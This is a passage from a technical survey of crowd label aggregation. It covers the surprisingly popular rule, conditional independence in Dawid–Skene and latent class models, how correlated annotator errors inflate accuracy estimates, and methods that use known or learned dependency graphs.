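When an annotator's errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the annotator gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one exactly when its accuracy exceeds $1/K$. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) spread language models' errors evenly by shuffling the answer options before each question. A model with accuracy $x$ then picks each wrong position with probability $(1-x)/(K-1)$, averaged over questions, which is less than $x$ exactly when $x>1/K$. But shuffling doesn't make a wrong answer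 less tempting, so models that share a misconception still choose the same option. Their mistake then shows up as dependence between their votes instead of in the confusion matrix.

The worst case for all of these methods is a crowd in which most annotators are less accurate than chance. Suppose seven of ten independent annotators are 20% accurate and three are 80% accurate, with balanced classes. A method that assumes most annotators beat chance, or that the average annotator does, selects the wrong version, in which the seven are 80% accurate and the three are 20% accurate. Bayes' rule then mislabels 98% of items, compared with 2% under the right version. Every item that should have a 99% chance of being positive gets a 99% chance of being negative.

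### When most people are wrong about one question

People who try to answer correctly are rarely wrong on most questions, but a majority can be wrong on a particular one. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most people also say yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which is correct.

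Weighting votes by confidence can fail, even though we might expect the people who know about Harrisburg to be surer of their answers. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can work in general, even with infinitely many respondents who reason perfectly. In their model, respondents don't know which answer is true, but they do know how likely each answer was beforehand and how people would vote if each answer were true. Each respondent applies Bayes' rule to some private evidence.

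Let $f_k$ be the share of respondents with evidence $k$, and let $c_k$ be the probability they give to an arbitrarily chosen answer. Suppose evidence $k$ has an overall prior probability proportional to $f_k/c_k$, and respondents with that evidence have the same confidence as before. If the chosen answer is true, then by Bayes' rule the share of respondents with evidence $k$ is proportional to $c_k\times f_k/c_k=f_k$, which is what the analyst saw. So the same votes and confidences could have arisen whichever answer is correct.

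Their numerical versions of the two questions show this happening:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if "yes" is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if "no" is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters, no voters | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| Average prediction of the share voting yes | 81% | 42% |

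Only the last row would help an analyst who doesn't know the first four. Prelec and colleagues therefore ask each respondent to predict how others will vote, and choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than respondents predicted on average. For Philadelphia, "yes" gets 67% of the vote against a prediction of 81%, so the rule chooses "no". For Columbia, "yes" gets 67% against a prediction of 42%, so the rule chooses "yes".

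The rule works because each respondent's prediction is a weighted average of two voting rates, one for each possible answer. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) writes the argument as a chain of inequalities, which for Philadelphia is

$$\frac23<\frac57<\frac67<\frac{20}{21}.$$

The outer numbers are the shares of people who would vote yes if the true answer were "no" and if it were "yes". The inner numbers are the shares that no voters and yes voters predict. The actual share equals one of the outer numbers, so it is below every prediction if the answer is "no" and above every prediction if it is "yes".

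This argument also assumes better-than-chance voting, in the sense that an answer must attract more votes when it is true than when it is false. This is the condition $b>a$ from the two-class model, with possible worlds in place of items. The respondents to the Philadelphia question meet it, with an informedness of $20/21-2/3=2/7$, even though most of them are wrong. Majority voting needs the correct answer to get more than half the votes, whereas the surprisingly popular rule replaces that fixed threshold with one that the respondents supply.

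Prelec and colleagues derive the condition by assuming that everyone votes by the same cutoff, such as voting yes when they think "yes" is more likely than not. They also assume an unlimited number of respondents, whose evidence is independent given the true answer and who know the voting rates for both answers. Real people won't know these rates exactly, and a follow-up, *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), treats their predictions as noisy approximations to the Bayesian calculation.

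The rule still gives the correct answer if people predict the vote for whichever answer they think more likely. People who find the prediction too hard and say 50% pull the rule towards the majority answer. In the Philadelphia example, the rule returns the majority's wrong answer once about 46% of respondents do this. If the available evidence is misleading, the rule returns the answer that best fits that evidence, which may be false.

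With more than two answers, several can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues give a different formula for this case, which requires the people who vote for an answer to give it a higher probability than anyone else does. This condition can fail. Suppose answer 1 is correct and its voters give it a 40% chance, while the voters for answer 2 give answer 1 a 45% chance and their own answer 55%. The formula chooses the answer whose voters give the correct answer the highest probability, so it chooses answer 2. Predicting votes on whole rankings is harder still, since five alternatives have 120 possible orders. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) develops a version in which each person predicts just one alternative or one ranking.

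### Tests of the surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes/no items. Three groups of students answered 50 questions, each asking whether a state's largest city was its capital. Online workers answered 80 general-knowledge questions, 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and gallery professionals and graduate students judged whether 90 artworks were worth more than \$30,000. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items where respondents also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

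The rule reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, even though the researchers had chosen questions that the majority in pilot surveys got wrong about half the time. The online workers' average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, so the rule behaved much like a majority vote. State capitals suit the rule unusually well because people who know the right answer also know why others get it wrong.

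The art study shows a bias that the rule can correct. Respondents know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. For a work worth \$100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging it expensive, but the majority verdict was "expensive" only about 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

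Forecasts have been less favourable ground. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies, in which people predicted American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games. They report that an earlier football study by Lee and colleagues had found the rule less accurate than a simple majority, even among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Their own results, as the percentage of correct predictions, were:

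| | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| Football, high scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| Elections, all online workers | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| Elections, high scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| Basketball, mostly fans and bettors | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

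The rule came first in all three groups with demonstrated knowledge, but it beat majority voting by only 2.5 football games out of 216, 3.5 elections out of 110 and 6.5 basketball games out of 465, counting ties as half. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Small studies would often fail to detect an advantage even if the theory were exactly right. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with ideal respondents, 50 questions and 30 people per question, the rule was significantly better than majority voting in only about 40% of studies. Forecasting is also a harder setting for the rule, because nobody yet knows the outcome in the way that some people know Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

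Ai and colleagues compare the surprisingly popular rule with majority voting for language models. They calculate the models' predictions from how often pairs of models agree across many questions, rather than asking for them. They prove that the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting. In their main model, however, every language model does at least as well as guessing, and errors are independent and evenly spread, so there is no shared misconception for the rule to correct. Real language models may well share misconceptions. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of ordinary sampling.

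## Conditional independence: what it demands and how it fails

The Dawid–Skene model also assumes conditional independence, which means that among items with the same true label, knowing how some annotators voted does not change the probability of any other annotator's vote. A single well-chosen gold label can settle which class is which, but it cannot ensure that this assumption holds.

Conditional independence differs from plain independence, under which votes would be unrelated. If two annotators are each 80% accurate on two balanced classes, unrelated votes would agree on 50% of items, whereas conditionally independent votes would agree on 68%. Accurate annotators necessarily agree often, and the assumption fixes how often they are both wrong, which is 4% of items in this example.

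Annotators who work separately can still violate conditional independence. For example, two radiologists who have never met may both miss a tumour that lies behind a rib. Using very different annotators doesn't guarantee independence either, because they violate the assumption if their mistakes never fall on the same item. Two such annotators, each 80% accurate, would agree on only 60% of items. If the triplet formula were applied to them and a third, independent annotator of the same accuracy, the estimated accuracy of each of the first two would be 72%. Even identical instruments can satisfy the assumption if all their errors come from random noise in each reading.

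### Four causes of dependence

The simplest reason conditional independence fails is copying, as when a second reader can see the first reader's report. Shared training has a similar effect even when annotators have no contact. Two radiologists who learned from the same teacher that a certain faint shadow is harmless will both dismiss it, and language models trained on overlapping text can also share mistakes. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, therefore advise researchers who label texts with language models to use different model families and to vary the prompts at random.

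Annotators may also rely on the same evidence. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe four tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Two detect antibodies, so both tend to miss patients who produce few. The other two detect the parasite or its proteins, so both are more likely to be positive when many parasites are circulating. Shared evidence can also cause tests to give false positives together. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, give the example of urine tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, in people who have blood in their urine for some other reason.

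Independence also fails when some items are hard for every annotator. Light infections are easy to miss with any test, and some documents are difficult for every language model. Suppose each annotator is 95% accurate on an easy half of the items and 65% accurate on a hard half, with independent errors within each half. Each is 80% accurate overall, but any two are both wrong on 6.25% of items, instead of the 4% that independence would give. The excess of 2.25 percentage points equals the variance of their accuracy across items, $0.15^2$. With balanced classes, the triplet formula gives three such annotators an estimated accuracy of 83.5% each, instead of 80%. An analyst who could tell which items were hard would recover 95% and 65% by applying the formula to each half separately. Egami and Shin build on this idea by assuming independence given both the true label and measured features of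 the text, which works as long as those features capture whatever makes a text difficult.

### When one annotator copies another

Take three annotators, A, B and C, who are each 80% accurate on two balanced classes. B copies A, and C's errors are independent of theirs. A and B always agree, so their covariance is 1. C agrees with each of them on 68% of items, which gives a covariance of 0.36. The triplet formula then returns

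$$\delta_A^2=\delta_B^2=\frac{1\times0.36}{0.36}=1,\qquad \delta_C^2=\frac{0.36\times0.36}{1}=0.1296.$$

It estimates A's and B's accuracy at 100% and C's at 68%. The latent class matches A's vote on every item, so C's estimated accuracy is just how often C agrees with A. The fit is perfect because two flawless annotators and a third who is 68% accurate would produce the same vote table.

The resulting labels are A's votes, and they are right 80% of the time. No method could do better with these annotators, since the odds are even when A and C disagree. But the model assigns a probability of 100% to every label, when the true probability is 94% if C agrees with A and 50% if C doesn't. If C is the best annotator, the labels are also less accurate than they could be. For example, if C were 95% accurate, the formula would still give accuracies of 100% for A and B, and 77% for C. The analyst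 would then side with A whenever A and C disagreed, although C would be right far more often in those cases.

Partial copying has milder effects. In the table, B copies A on some share of items, chosen at random, and votes independently with 80% accuracy on the rest.

| Share of items copied | Agreement of A and B | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
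| 5% | 69.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| 20% | 74.4% | 84.9% | 75.8% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 71.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |

### Pepe and Janes on three diagnostic tests

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, set out to show what the fitted model does with the raw data, because they thought practitioners were trusting a black box. For three tests, they derived the maximum-likelihood estimates in closed form. These are equivalent to the formulas that Jaffe and colleagues later gave. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who test positive on test $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the covariance of tests $i$ and $j$, with results coded as 1 and 0. If the tests are better than chance, then

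$$\hat\psi_i=p_i+\sqrt{C_i}\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat\pi}{\hat\pi}},\qquad 1-\hat\eta_i=p_i-\sqrt{C_i}\sqrt{\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}},\qquad C_1=\frac{s_{12}s_{13}}{s_{23}},$$

with $C_2$ and $C_3$ defined in the same way. As before, $\psi_i$ is sensitivity, $\eta_i$ specificity and $\pi$ prevalence. $C_1$ is the triplet formula in different units, and the estimated prevalence comes from the third moment.

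A test unrelated to the disease would be positive equally often in sick and healthy people, at the rate $p_i$. The estimates of a test's positive rate in the two groups both start from $p_i$ and move apart as its correlation with the other tests grows. The model attributes all correlation to the disease, so if two tests' errors are positively dependent, it overestimates their accuracy. Pepe and Janes conclude that dependence between two tests biases the estimates towards optimism, which is right for the dependent pair. The third test's accuracy can be underestimated, as C's was, because the inflated covariance is in the denominator of its formula.

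They tested this on 666 people who had taken three hearing tests and whose true hearing status was known. For test 1, $p_1=0.511$ and the covariances are $s_{12}=0.111$, $s_{13}=0.104$ and $s_{23}=0.092$, so $C_1=0.126$. With the fitted prevalence of 53.6%, that gives a sensitivity of 84.1%. The true prevalence was 42%, and the model was too optimistic about every test:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
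|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, fitted model | 84.1% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
| Sensitivity, true | 66.4% | 62.5% | 75.1% |
| False-positive rate, fitted model | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| False-positive rate, true | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |

Of the 389 people without impairment, 76 tested positive on all three tests, whereas independent errors would have produced about 30. The model estimated a 99% chance of impairment for anyone with three positive results, but only 63% of them were impaired. Based on the fitted probabilities, the rule would be to classify people as impaired if they had at least two positive results, which would miss 30% of the impaired and wrongly flag 42% of the others.

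In the working paper, Pepe and Janes "caution strongly" against using latent class analysis with only three tests, and say that nobody can endorse its results as scientific when the latent structure is unknowable. They expect the problem to persist with more tests, citing work by Albert and Dodd in which different dependence models gave very different accuracy estimates for the same data. Pepe and Janes are milder in the abstract of the journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), where they ask for careful justification of any assumption about dependence, based partly on a clear clinical definition of the disease and on biological knowledge of how the tests work. That standard is reasonable, but the hearing data show how badly an analysis can go wrong if it isn't met.

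### When the fitted error rates are too low

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains why the errors in such comparisons usually run in the same direction. He builds on a result that Uebersax published in 1988. Suppose an annotator votes "positive" at rate $a$ on items in the latent negative class and at a rate $t$, at least as high, on items in the latent positive class. Suppose also that, within a latent class, the true label says nothing more about this annotator's vote. If a share $w$ of the truly negative items has ended up in the latent positive class, the annotator's real false-positive rate is

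$$(1-w)\,a+w\,t\;\ge\;a.$$

The same argument applies to false negatives, so the model understates both error rates or, at best, gets them right.

The duplicate example satisfies the second condition for A and B but not for C. A's vote is identical to the latent class, so once the class is known, the true label gives no further information about the vote. For A, $a=0$, $t=1$ and $w=0.2$, which gives the correct false-positive rate of 20%. C's vote still depends on the true label when A's vote is known, and the model overstates C's error rate as 32% instead of 20%. Spencer notes that the condition follows if all items in a latent class behave alike. A good fit doesn't establish that they do, because the two-class model fits the duplicate example perfectly even though the condition fails for C.

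He also reports a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau in which 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade. The model estimated that the first and third questions missed 2.1% and 1.2% of those who had received a D or an F. According to the registrar's records, they missed 26.2% and 25.0%, presumably because people who had forgotten a bad grade or preferred to hide it gave the same wrong answer each time. The published rates imply that about 60% of the graduates had such a grade, whereas the model's rates imply 45%.

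The model also misestimates prevalence, so it can understate an error rate while overstating the number of errors. On the first question, it estimates a false-positive rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 2.9%, but it estimates that false positives make up about 1.4% of all respondents when the true share is 1.2%. Spencer points out that this matters in criminal justice, where people care about the ratio of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals.

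For models that include other information about each case, he derives a lower bound on the true error rate. In 271 American criminal trials, a model that used ratings of the strength of the evidence estimated that juries convicted 25% of defendants who should have been acquitted, and that judges would have convicted 37%. Under his conditions, the true rate for juries is at least about as high as the estimate, but the estimate for judges could be up to 18 percentage points too high. The trials were not a random sample, and he warns against generalizing from them.

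### What four annotators can test

With three annotators, the two-class model has as many parameters as there are free label-pattern frequencies, so none are left over to check the model. The data can still contradict it if the covariances have impossible signs or an estimated rate falls outside 0–100%, but dependence like that in the hearing data produces neither. With $M$ annotators, $2^M-2M-2$ frequencies are left over, which is six for four annotators and twenty for five.

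Two of the six restrictions involve only pairs. Under conditional independence, each covariance is $(1-b^2)\delta_i\delta_j$, so

$$c_{12}c_{34}=c_{13}c_{24}=c_{14}c_{23}=(1-b^2)^2\,\delta_1\delta_2\delta_3\delta_4.$$

Three more restrictions require all four third moments to give the same class imbalance, and the last fixes how often each combination of the four annotators' votes occurs. Adding a fourth annotator, D, who is independent and 80% accurate, reveals the copying in the earlier example, because the product $c_{AB}c_{CD}$ is 0.36 while the other two products are both 0.13.

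The votes still don't show which pair has related errors, because an excess in $c_{AB}c_{CD}$ could come from A and B or from C and D. In this example, the whole vote table fits equally well if A and B are perfect and C and D are 68% accurate with related errors. An analyst who chose that explanation would wrongly accuse C and D of copying.

Passing the test doesn't prove independence either. Four annotators who all find the same half of the items hard, as in the earlier example, have covariances of 0.45 for every pair. The three products are therefore equal, and the dependence shows up only in the frequencies of four-way combinations. Some dependence passes all six restrictions. Suppose an analyst wants to know which comments are abusive, but all four annotators respond to whether a comment is angry, and the two properties match on 90% of comments in each class. If the annotators judge anger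 with 80% accuracy and their errors about anger are independent, the model fits exactly and estimates their accuracy at 80%, although they are right about abuse only 74% of the time. Their errors about abuse are dependent given whether a comment is abusive, and adding any number of annotators who make the same substitution would not reveal this.

### Simulations with the wrong dependence structure

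Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, studied how much damage dependence does when it goes undetected and how often standard checks find it. They simulated four tests, with dependence between tests 1 and 2 among people with the disease. They varied the sample size (500, 2,000 or 5,000), the prevalence (20% or 50%), the sensitivities and specificities (60% or 90%) and the correlation (0.5 or 0.9). They generated 1,000 datasets for each of the 504 resulting settings and fitted the conditional independence model to every dataset.

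The model overestimated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by up to about 40 points in the worst settings. Its 95% intervals for these two sensitivities contained the true value only 18% of the time, and about 5% of the time with 5,000 people. More data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. A chi-squared test of overall fit rejected the model in 67.5% of all datasets and in 50.7% of those with 500 people.

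Analysts also look for the dependent pair by comparing each pair's observed correlation with the one the model predicts. This check flagged tests 1 and 2 in 12.1% of datasets and tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, in 64.9%. The table shows four of the settings, all with 2,000 people, a prevalence of 50% and a correlation of 0.5.

| True accuracy | Bias in sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 | Chi-squared test rejects | Tests 1 and 2 flagged | Tests 3 and 4 flagged |
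|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sensitivities and specificities 90% | Slightly too high | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| As above, but tests 3 and 4 have 60% specificity | Slightly too high | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| All 60%, except 90% sensitivity for tests 3 and 4 | 34 points too high | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Tests 1 and 2 at 60%, tests 3 and 4 at 90% | None on average | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the first row, dependence raises the agreement of tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. The model comes close, predicting 86%, because it overestimates the accuracy of those tests, but it then predicts too little agreement between tests 3 and 4. In the last row, the accurate pair agrees most, so the model fits that pair and leaves the excess agreement of tests 1 and 2 unexplained. Okkaoglu and colleagues suggest that the model tends to fit whichever pair agrees most. A rejection is therefore a poor guide to how biased the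 estimates are, and the usual practice of adding a dependence term for the flagged pair will often apply it to the wrong pair.

Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated data from 12 models with settings based on real tests, generating 1,250 datasets for each model at each of three sample sizes. The conditional independence model gave biased estimates in the settings based on leishmaniasis, childhood tuberculosis and a set of related antibody tests, and larger samples barely reduced the bias. In the HIV settings, it fitted badly but its estimates were unbiased, and its intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. Only two of the four HIV tests were dependent, and the other two each detected more than 99% of infections.

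### How much harm mild dependence does

Defenders of the model argue that no assumption holds exactly and that small violations often do little damage. The triplet formula supports this when dependence changes the covariance only slightly. If dependence multiplies the covariance of annotators 1 and 2 by $1+e$, it multiplies their estimated informedness by $\sqrt{1+e}$ and divides annotator 3's by the same factor. A 10% increase in the covariance therefore changes each estimate by about 5%.

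The error in the estimates depends on how large the extra covariance is relative to the covariance the true label produces. Suppose shared errors make two annotators agree on 2.5 percentage points more items than they would if their errors were independent. If all three annotators are 80% accurate, the formula gives 82% for each of the pair and 78% for the third. If all three are 60% accurate, it gives 65% and 57%, which overstates the pair's advantage over guessing by half. The defence is therefore weakest for crowds of weak annotators, where aggregation would be most useful.

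The HIV settings and the last row of the table suggest another favourable case, in which at least two accurate annotators are independent of each other and of the dependent pair. The accurate annotators largely determine the latent class, so the dependent pair can't shift it towards their shared mistakes. Recognising this case requires outside knowledge of which annotators are accurate, because the votes alone don't distinguish two accurate annotators from two who agree because one copies the other.

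Wrongly assuming conditional independence can still give better estimates than treating an imperfect test as perfect. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 people and five tests, one of which was a bacterial culture that missed about a third of infections. Treating the culture as perfect underestimated the specificities of the other four tests by 10 to 20 points, and the intervals never contained the true values. A model that wrongly assumed conditional independence estimated those specificities with almost no bias. However, it underestimated the culture's specificity when the other tests were dependent among infected people. This bias grew with the strength of the dependence, and fewer than 15% of the intervals contained the true value.

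Koukounari and colleagues found that choosing the wrong dependence model often mattered much less than having no gold labels. They simulated five schistosomiasis tests in 36 scenarios and fitted three models to each dataset. With 250 people, a prevalence of 8% and varying difficulty, the bias in estimated sensitivities ranged from −40 to +20 percentage points without gold labels. Gold labels for a fifth of the people reduced the bias to at most about 10 points, even when the fitted model wrongly assumed conditional independence. Without gold labels, the three models sometimes agreed closely when all of them were wrong.

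## Known or limited dependence: when identification survives

Annotators' accuracies can be identifiable even when some of their errors are related. Suppose B copies A on half the items, C and D err independently of both and of each other, and all four are 80% accurate on balanced classes. The triplet formula gives A an accuracy of 91% when applied to A, B and C, but the correct 80% when applied to A, C and D, because it uses only covariances between annotators whose errors are unrelated in the second case. An analyst who knows that A and B are the dependent pair can recover all four accuracies.

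### A known dependency graph

Ratner and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. The analyst supplies a graph with a node for each source and a line between any two sources whose votes remain related once the true label and all the other votes are known. The graph doesn't have to show how strong the dependence is. In the simplest case, the sources form clusters, and once the true label is known, votes are dependent only within a cluster. If the graph has another shape, the analyst can add lines until it fits this case, or use an extended version of the method.

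Imagine a covariance matrix that includes the true label alongside the votes. In the inverse of that matrix, the entry for two sources is zero whenever the graph has no line between them. Nobody can compute this inverse, because nobody observes the true label, but the formula for inverting a matrix in blocks relates it to something observable:

$$K_O=\Sigma_O^{-1}+zz^\top.$$

Here $\Sigma_O$ is the covariance matrix of the votes, and $K_O$ is the part of the full inverse that concerns the sources. The list $z$ has one unknown number per source and depends on how the sources' votes vary with the true label. For every pair without a line, the left-hand side is zero, so

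$$z_iz_j=-(\Sigma_O^{-1})_{ij}.$$

Each independent pair therefore gives the product of two unknowns, just as each covariance did under full independence.

In the example, the entry of $\Sigma_O^{-1}$ is −0.204 for A or B paired with C or D, and −0.306 for C and D. The analyst ignores the entry for A and B. Then $z_A^2=0.204\times0.204/0.306=0.136$, so $z_A$ is 0.369, and $z_C$ is 0.553. The covariances between the votes and the true label are

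$$\frac{\Sigma_Oz}{\sqrt{c}},\qquad c=\frac{1+z^\top\Sigma_Oz}{\Sigma_S},$$

where $\Sigma_S$ is the variance of the true label, which is 1 for balanced classes coded as +1 and −1. All four covariances come out at 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%.

To check whether the solution is unique, Ratner and colleagues square both sides of each equation and take logarithms:

$$\log z_i^2+\log z_j^2=\log\big((\Sigma_O^{-1})_{ij}\big)^2.$$

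This is a linear system with one equation per independent pair. If no entry on the right is zero, the sizes of the $z_i$ are unique exactly when the system's rank equals the number of unknowns. The rank depends only on the graph, so an analyst can check it before collecting any votes.

| Sources | Dependent pairs | Equations | Rank | Unknowns | Unique up to sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One | 2 | 2 | 3 | No |
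| 4 | One | 5 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Two, with no source in common | 4 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 6 | Three, with no source in common | 12 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

The full system also has unknowns for the joint votes of dependent sources, but they don't change these answers. The third row has as many equations as unknowns, but any three of the equations imply the fourth. Separate clusters meet the condition exactly when there are at least three of them. Three is also the minimum number of annotators when all are independent, so a cluster counts as one annotator however many sources it contains.

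The method makes the usual assumption about which sources beat chance, and the analyst must also know the class balance or estimate it separately. With more than two classes, it assumes that each source wrongly reports a given label at the same rate for every other true class. In simulations, Ratner and colleagues recovered the accuracies despite many dependent pairs of sources, while a model that assumed independence failed.

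The main drawback is that the graph has to be right. As in the earlier example of full copying, the votes fit equally well if C and D are the dependent pair. An analyst who marks C and D as dependent, instead of A and B, gets accuracies of 91% for A and B and 72% for C and D.

### Learning the graph from the votes

The votes can sometimes reveal the graph when there are many sources and few dependencies. Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, rearrange the same equation:

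$$\Sigma_O^{-1}=K_O-zz^\top.$$

If few pairs are dependent, $K_O$ is mostly zeros. The matrix $zz^\top$ has rank one, and its entries are spread over all the sources because every source responds to the true label. The method fits a mostly-zero matrix and a low-rank matrix that together best explain the observed covariances, penalising nonzero entries in the first and rank in the second. It then draws a line between two sources if their entry in the first matrix is above a chosen threshold.

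The split is unique only if neither part can imitate the other. With four sources, a line between A and B can be exchanged for a line between C and D by changing $z$. With many sources, a different $z$ would alter so many entries that a few lines could no longer make up the difference. Let $d$ be the largest number of dependencies that any source has. Varma and colleagues prove that the split is unique if the number of sources is at least

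$$40.96\,d^2\left(\frac{c_{\max}\,a_{\max}}{c_{\min}\,a_{\min}}\right)^2,$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest covariances between a source and the true label, and $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest covariances among the sources. Even if both ratios equal one, this requires 41 sources when each has at most one dependency and 164 when each has at most two. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work with fewer.

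The number of items required depends on the pattern of dependence. An earlier method by Bach and colleagues needs on the order of $m\log m$ items for $m$ sources. The method of Varma and colleagues needs only about $d^2\log m$ if one strongly correlated cluster dominates the other sources, which matches the best possible rate when the true labels are visible. Such a cluster does the most damage to a majority vote and is also the easiest to detect.

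They tested the method on four tasks by training a classifier on the aggregated labels. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Task | Sources | Majority vote | Independence assumed | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive bone tumours in X-rays | 17 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
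| Chemical–disease relations in abstracts | 33 | 47.7 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Action or romance in film plots | 5 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

The graph for the tumour task makes sense, with two clusters of three rules, one using the sharpness of the tumour's edge and the other its shape. But the theorem would require at least 164 sources for this task, which has only 17. For the film plots, the method puts four of the five sources in one cluster, and for the photographs it links two of the three. Both graphs leave only two clusters, so they don't meet Ratner and colleagues' condition. Any identification in those two tasks must therefore come from further restrictions in the fitted model. The higher scores alone don't show that the estimated accuracies are right.

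### Groups with a shared opinion

A group model is more specific about why annotators in a cluster agree. In the version Ibrahim and colleagues describe in their 2024 survey, each group has a hidden opinion about every item, and its members report that opinion with independent errors. The groups' opinions are independent given the true label. The hidden opinion may represent shared training, nearby sensors that pick up the same disturbance, or a confounder that affects several language-model judges.

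Let $\Xi_g(z,k)$ be the probability that group $g$ holds opinion $z$ when the true label is $k$, and let $A_m(j,z)$ now be the probability that annotator $m$ reports $j$ when their group's opinion is $z$. The probability of a pattern of votes given the true label is

$$P(v\mid k)=\prod_g\sum_z\Xi_g(z,k)\prod_{m\in g}A_m(v_m,z).$$

If there is only one group, averaging over the true label gives

$$P(v)=\sum_z\Big[\sum_kd(k)\,\Xi(z,k)\Big]\prod_mA_m(v_m,z).$$

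The true label appears only inside the square brackets, which give the share of items on which the group holds opinion $z$. If that opinion is "positive" on half the items, the votes would look the same whether it always matched the truth or was unrelated to it. Recruiting more members wouldn't help, because their votes would only reveal the group's opinion more precisely.

With two classes, a member's informedness about the true label equals their informedness about the group's opinion times the group's informedness about the true label. This is why the annotators who judged anger with 80% accuracy were right about abuse only 74% of the time. With two groups, we can recover only the product of their informedness values, as with two annotators. Three groups whose opinions are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate are identifiable, just as three annotators with those accuracies would be.

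To fit the model, analysts use spectral clustering to sort annotators into groups by how strongly their votes correlate. They then apply a Dawid–Skene method within each group to estimate its opinions, and combine those opinions to estimate the true labels. In a simulation with 80 annotators, four groups and three classes, methods were more accurate when they estimated the groups than when they skipped that step. Ibrahim and colleagues list the approach as having no identifiability guarantee. It assumes that every annotator belongs to exactly one group and that groups share no source of error.

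### When dependence helps

So far there has been one true label per item. Some problems have several hidden variables, such as two diseases that a patient may or may not have, each with its own tests. Gu (2022), in *Blessing of dependence*, studies models in which each test responds directly to only one of several yes/no hidden variables, and asks how many tests each variable needs:

| Tests per hidden variable | Are the error rates identifiable? |
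|---|---|
| One | No |
| Two | Only if the hidden variable is related to the others |
| Three or more | Always |

The middle row follows from the three-annotator argument. Let tests 1 and 2 detect disease X with 90% and 80% accuracy, and let test 3 detect disease Y with 90% accuracy. Each disease affects half the patients, and 75% of patients have both diseases or neither. Given whether a patient has X, the three test results are independent, because test 3 depends on X only through Y. Test 3 is therefore a weak test for X, with informedness 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as a 70% accurate annotator. The three tests have the same covariances as the earlier annotators who were 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, so the triplet formula recovers test 1's accuracy in the same way. If the diseases were unrelated, test 3 would be a random guess about X, and only tests 1 and 2 would provide information about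 it.

Gu also shows that two tests per hidden variable are enough to work out which tests measure the same variable. Strong dependence between the hidden variables makes this grouping harder. If two diseases always occurred together, no data could show which tests were for which disease. Weak dependence makes the error rates harder to estimate. Gu simulated 100 parameter settings, and the 20 with the largest estimation errors lay close to the settings in which the hidden variables are independent.

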